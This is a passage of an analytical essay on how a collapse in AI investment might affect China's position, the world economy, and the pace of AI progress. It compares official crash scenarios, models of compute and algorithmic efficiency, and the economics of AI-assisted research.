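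China's government is a large investor in AI. Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach as much as $98 billion in 2025, including about $56 billion from the government. A state AI fund started that year with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Most of this money is for chips, data centres and young companies, so it is not comparable with a research budget. But the government may keep funding Chinese developers for political reasons when private investors would stop.

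### Would an American crash help China?

Chatham House argues that if money became scarce, American developers would shrink, raise their prices and concentrate on rich customers and the military. Chinese companies, backed by both state and private money, would offer cheaper open models to the rest of the world, especially developing countries. Once those countries had built Chinese AI into their infrastructure, switching would be expensive. Chatham House calls this "only one hypothetical future".

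The claim about funding is partly right. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China is less exposed because its policy favours using AI in factories, logistics and public services over developing frontier models for their own sake. But spending on factory AI could hold up while frontier research fell, and developers such as Zhipu also need investors.

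American prices might not rise, either. Loss-making developers would want to charge more, but a crash would leave spare chips that others could rent cheaply. Competition was already reducing Anthropic's prices during the boom, and Google could keep its own prices low to take customers from weaker rivals.

Much depends on whether AI has reached a plateau, as the December 2025 commentary assumed. If it has, Chinese companies would have time to match the best American models. If funding collapsed while AI could still advance, Google and Microsoft could keep improving their models, and Chinese companies offering cheap models would have to keep up.

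China might gain from cheaper hardware. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. If American demand falls, China should be able to get better prices, provided export controls let it buy. Chatham House expects that the US might tighten those controls after a crash.

A crash can hurt a Chinese company at first and still improve its position later, as Huawei's history after 2000 suggests. The telecom company's sales fell in 2002, and it reportedly came close to selling itself to Motorola the next year. But it eventually overtook the Western equipment makers that the crash had weakened.

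China's share of AI research could also rise while it does less research. Suppose American companies spend $100 billion on AI research and Chinese companies spend $20 billion. If the Americans cut by 30% and the Chinese by 10%, China's share of the combined spending rises from 17% to 20%, even though it spends $2 billion less. This seems more likely than an American crash causing Chinese research to grow.

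### Official crash scenarios

The IMF published three AI scenarios in October 2026 and gave no view on which was most likely. In the best one, AI raises productivity and the economy grows strongly without much inflation. In another, AI works but suppliers can't keep up, so prices and interest rates rise first. In the worst, AI or the profits from it disappoint, American investment and Asian exports fall, and share prices plunge.

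The OECD's pessimistic scenario, published in December, includes expensive energy as well as falling share prices, so its figures don't isolate the effect of an AI crash. The table also includes a scenario by Bloomberg's analysts.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, and cut investment sharply | GDP 1.1% lower by 2028, and 1.8% lower in the US |
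| OECD | Energy stays dear, shares fall further, and investors demand higher returns for risk | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg | US shares fall 20%, risky borrowing gets dearer, and data centre investment pauses | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year, with US growth close to zero |

The IMF figures come from 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网 instead reports that the crash would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. Unless growth had been unusually strong before the crash, a fall of that size in one year would leave GDP at least 1.3% lower, so the two reports may describe different versions of the scenario. AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026) gives the OECD's figure for 2028. The OECD otherwise expects growth of 3.3% in 2027, so its bad scenario implies about 2.6%, a slowdown but not a global recession.

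The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so its crash scenario describes damage beyond an ordinary slowdown. The IMF also recognises that a crash doesn't require AI to fail. Its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that stronger competition could reduce expected profits, and therefore investment, even if AI raised productivity as hoped.

The Bank of England has described how a crash might spread but has not published a comparable estimate of lost output. It warned that investors who had borrowed to buy shares, or had crowded into the same rising ones, could make a fall much worse, according to Hedgeweek. The Bank had already warned that lenders would lose money too, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In April 2026, it told members of parliament that it was simulating AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks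 to financial system* (2026).

None of the figures reported from these scenarios is an estimate of research spending. The OECD comes closest when it warns about compute for AI development, but it gives no amount. National accounts normally count research and development as investment, along with buildings and equipment, so a forecast fall in investment may include some lost research. The fall could equally come almost entirely from buildings and equipment, as Meta's cut did in 2023.

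## Would less spending slow AI progress itself?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that disappointing revenue could sharply reduce investment in larger training runs. Further gains would then depend more on better methods. If these didn't arrive quickly enough, slower progress could lead companies to spend less, which would slow progress further.

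### What frozen budgets would do

A developer can improve a model by using more training compute or by finding a method that needs less. Effective compute combines the two, so ten times the compute counts the same as a method that needs a tenth as much. Fogelson and colleagues calculate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying together the growth in investment, chip efficiency and algorithmic efficiency.

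According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product of these roughly matches the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch has measured since 2020. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore grows about thirtyfold a year.

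If training budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would still multiply training compute by about 1.5 each year. If methods also kept improving as before, effective compute would grow ninefold. General measures of capability rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the slowdown is smaller than it looks. The last column of the table therefore compares growth on a logarithmic scale.

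| Case | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Months per tenfold increase | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5× | 6× | 30× | 8 | 100% |
| Frozen budgets, methods unaffected | 1.5× | 6× | 9× | 13 | 65% |
| Frozen budgets, methods improve half as much | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 18 | 44% |
| Frozen budgets, methods slow as much as compute | 1.5× | 1.6× | 2.4× | 32 | 25% |

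Even a spending cut would not necessarily stop AI progress. If budgets fell by 30% a year, better chips would keep training compute roughly level. If methods kept improving at their recent rate, AI would then progress at about 53% of its recent pace.

The sixfold estimate is uncertain. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. At those shares, freezing budgets would leave progress at 70% to 85% of its current pace, if algorithmic progress didn't slow too. With a lower estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic growth, the figure would be 58%.

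### How far the loop could go

Suppose progress slows by 10% for a reason unrelated to money, and companies respond by slowing the growth of compute by the same percentage. If methods are unaffected, the slower compute growth slows progress by about another 5%, which leads to a further, smaller cut in compute growth, and so on. The total slowdown settles at about 19%.

If methods also slow, as in the 44% case, each round is about three quarters as large as the last, and the total slowdown reaches about 39%. If methods slow as much as compute does, the rounds don't shrink, and the loop continues until something else stops it. The size of the slowdown depends just as much on how strongly companies react. If they responded half as strongly, the three totals would be about 13%, 16% and 20%.

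Companies might not respond at all. Chip makers kept raising their research budgets as returns fell, and the big AI spenders did not cut back after any of the market scares of 2025 and 2026. The loop would also be slow. Research budgets took about two years to fall after the dot-com peak, and Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes another two years to build. A new method or a new source of money could interrupt the loop in that time.

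Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, contains the same loop running upwards. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms, the resulting AI automates more of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the basic version, a planner who can see far ahead chooses how much to invest. The model can help estimate what steady investment might be worth, but not how likely investors are to pull out, because a planner like that never panics.

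### Do better methods need more compute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most pessimistic answer. They assume that compute for experiments, and not researchers' time, limits the discovery of new methods. After a short adjustment, their model gives:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A company that ran the same number of experiments every year would get less and less from them, so it needs growing compute to keep the same pace. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of AI's time horizon. The 25% case in the table follows this rule.

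Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

They tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at several sizes, so compute was the main difference. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, although it showed signs of levelling off among the largest models. This supports the assumed link between compute and capability, but provides no evidence on whether experiments need ever more compute to produce new methods, the assumption that makes the forecast so pessimistic.

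Later evidence also counts against strict proportionality between compute growth and AI progress. The time horizon now doubles about twice as fast as it did in their data, but Epoch AI still estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Research compute may have grown faster than training compute, which would make these figures partly consistent with the theory, but a new method seems able to change the pace of progress without a matching change in compute.

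To examine whether researchers can make up for missing compute, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined researchers and compute between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative prices change. A value well above 1 means one can easily replace the other, and a value near zero means a company needs both in fixed proportions.

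They got both answers, depending on how they measured compute. When they measured it in raw calculations, the elasticity was about 2.6. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model, it was indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because compute has become much cheaper relative to pay, but experiments on the largest models have become more expensive as those models have grown.

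The study has only 27 yearly observations and a poor measure of research compute. Based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed.

Even if that estimate is right, frozen budgets wouldn't necessarily stop new methods from appearing. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its best model. If its next model is ten times larger and its research compute stays the same, it can run only one experiment at that ratio. If the model stays the same size, it can still run ten. Research would suffer more if the company cut experiments to keep paying for its big training runs.

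A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt falls between the two estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to analyse Anthropic's recent progress:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Halving research compute would slow software progress by about 27%, and the company would need about 76% more labour to make up for it. Research compute would have to fall by about two thirds to slow algorithmic growth from sixfold to threefold. Freezing research compute would not slow progress at first, but progress could still slow later as ideas got harder to find. The 44% case therefore looks too pessimistic for a freeze and more realistic for a deep cut.

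### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design cuts the cost of a small model by 10% but quadruples the efficiency of a model 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, developers would never get most of the benefit.

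Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes most measured algorithmic progress to a handful of methods like this. Patel and Han (2026) provide some indirect support in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. Methods that work only at scale could explain part of the gap between that figure and sixfold, but so could the study's limits, since it used only public methods and fairly easy tests and left out later training.

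Davidson thinks the problem is small in practice because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. In another of his made-up examples, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. With compute held level, the gain would have been 2.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, the company would therefore lose about a quarter of its algorithmic progress if its training runs stopped growing. The same reduction would lower the sixfold estimate to about 3.9-fold growth a year and leave an overall pace of about 52%.

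### Where the recent gains came from

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

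A training run of that size would cost about $140 million. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours. Ten such runs would use about a fifth of the roughly $6.5 billion of compute that Anthropic had for research and other internal work in the first half of 2026.

The rest must have gone mainly to experiments and to running AI for Anthropic's own staff, so progress may take a lot of compute even if training runs take little. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The claim also covers only most of the models, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Anthropic has not published how much each new method contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*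 (2026).

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from feedback after its initial training on text (pretraining). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

OpenAI's record offers some evidence of what happens when pretraining stalls. By OpenAI's own measurements, pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

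*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives a plausible range of four to ten times and notes that measures of capability have not sped up to match. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, so some of the change could be an artefact of the measurement.

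One explanation, which gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated ideas and spare compute all at once. gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from about March 2026 brought together two years of research.

If that is right, some of the progress lost in a downturn could return quickly when larger training runs resumed. OpenAI's experience is good evidence that progress can continue during a pause in larger pretraining runs. But it is much weaker evidence that progress would continue if companies cut experiments, because OpenAI had plenty of money for research throughout.

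### When a smaller budget buys more compute

The effect of a spending cut on compute also depends on prices. If a company spends 40% less while the price of compute halves, it can buy 20% more compute than before.

| Change in spending | Change in price | Change in compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| −40% | −50% | +20% |
| −40% | −20% | −25% |
| −40% | None | −40% |
| −40% | +20% | −50% |

Even without a crash, ordinary improvements in chips would halve the price of computing power in about 1.7 years at Epoch AI's estimated rate. These improvements are uneven, however. Epoch found almost none until the middle of 2024, then a rough doubling in computing power per dollar as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

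A crash could halve prices much faster if it left chips idle. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run. An owner who has already paid for it would rather rent it out for $1 than switch it off. But few chips were idle in late 2026. If buyers want 30% more compute than suppliers can provide, demand has to fall by 23% before any chips become idle. A smaller drop would mostly shorten the queue for compute, although developers would no longer have to pay extra for capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did.

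The effect on AI progress also depends on what causes the downturn. If customers lost interest in AI, compute would become cheaper. If voters blocked new data centres, compute could become scarcer and more expensive, and developers with smaller budgets would also get less compute for their money.

The number of chips is limited, so for one developer to get 20% more compute, others would have to use less. The extra research compute would come from customers who had stopped using AI or from developers that had failed. A company that had promised to pay boom-time prices for years would gain little, while Google or a new start-up with cash could rent the surplus.

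A surplus of chips could give researchers cheap compute through a short slump, but they would then lose it quickly if nobody had resumed buying. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5 times a year, so most chips in use are new. If every chip lasted five years and companies stopped buying more, about 95% of the computing power would remain after two years, about 60% after four, and none after five.

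### AI that does research

Using AI as a researcher could produce more research per dollar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of AI agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of compute. A week's pay for two researchers earning $500,000 a year each would be about $19,000.

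However, people had chosen a problem with a clear score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models. METR (2026) has proposed comparing costs on a wider range of work using an "expenditure horizon," the amount of spending at which AI and people make equal progress on a problem. If the horizon were $1,000, a company would do better to use AI for a $200 job and people for a $10,000 one. As horizons rise, a company that had to cut its payroll could keep more of its research going.

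But AI systems that do research need compute for their own reasoning as well as for their experiments. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary. The figure uses the prices OpenAI charges customers, so OpenAI's own cost is lower.

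If AI does some of the research, a cut in compute would also remove some of the labour. In Greenblatt's formula, halving compute slows software progress by 27% if people do all the work. If AI does half of it and also loses half of its compute, progress slows by about 38%. If AI does all of it, the slowdown is 50%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that could hold back AI that improves AI, including shortages of human labour, data and the compute needed to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models. Relieving one shortage can make another more important. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%, because so much else stays the same.

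Faster researchers also give a company a reason to buy more compute for them. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the research compute that Anthropic would have added to keep up with its faster researchers. If Tadepalli is right, automating research would not make a frontier developer less dependent on finance, because the developer would have to keep paying for compute to get the full benefit.

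The effect in a downturn would depend on whether AI developers still had access to chips. A developer that lost customers but had already paid for its compute could use the spare capacity to run AI systems that design experiments, even if it had too few people to design them. If its supplier went bankrupt or it had to cancel its contracts, it would lose the compute needed for both the experiments and the AI systems designing them.
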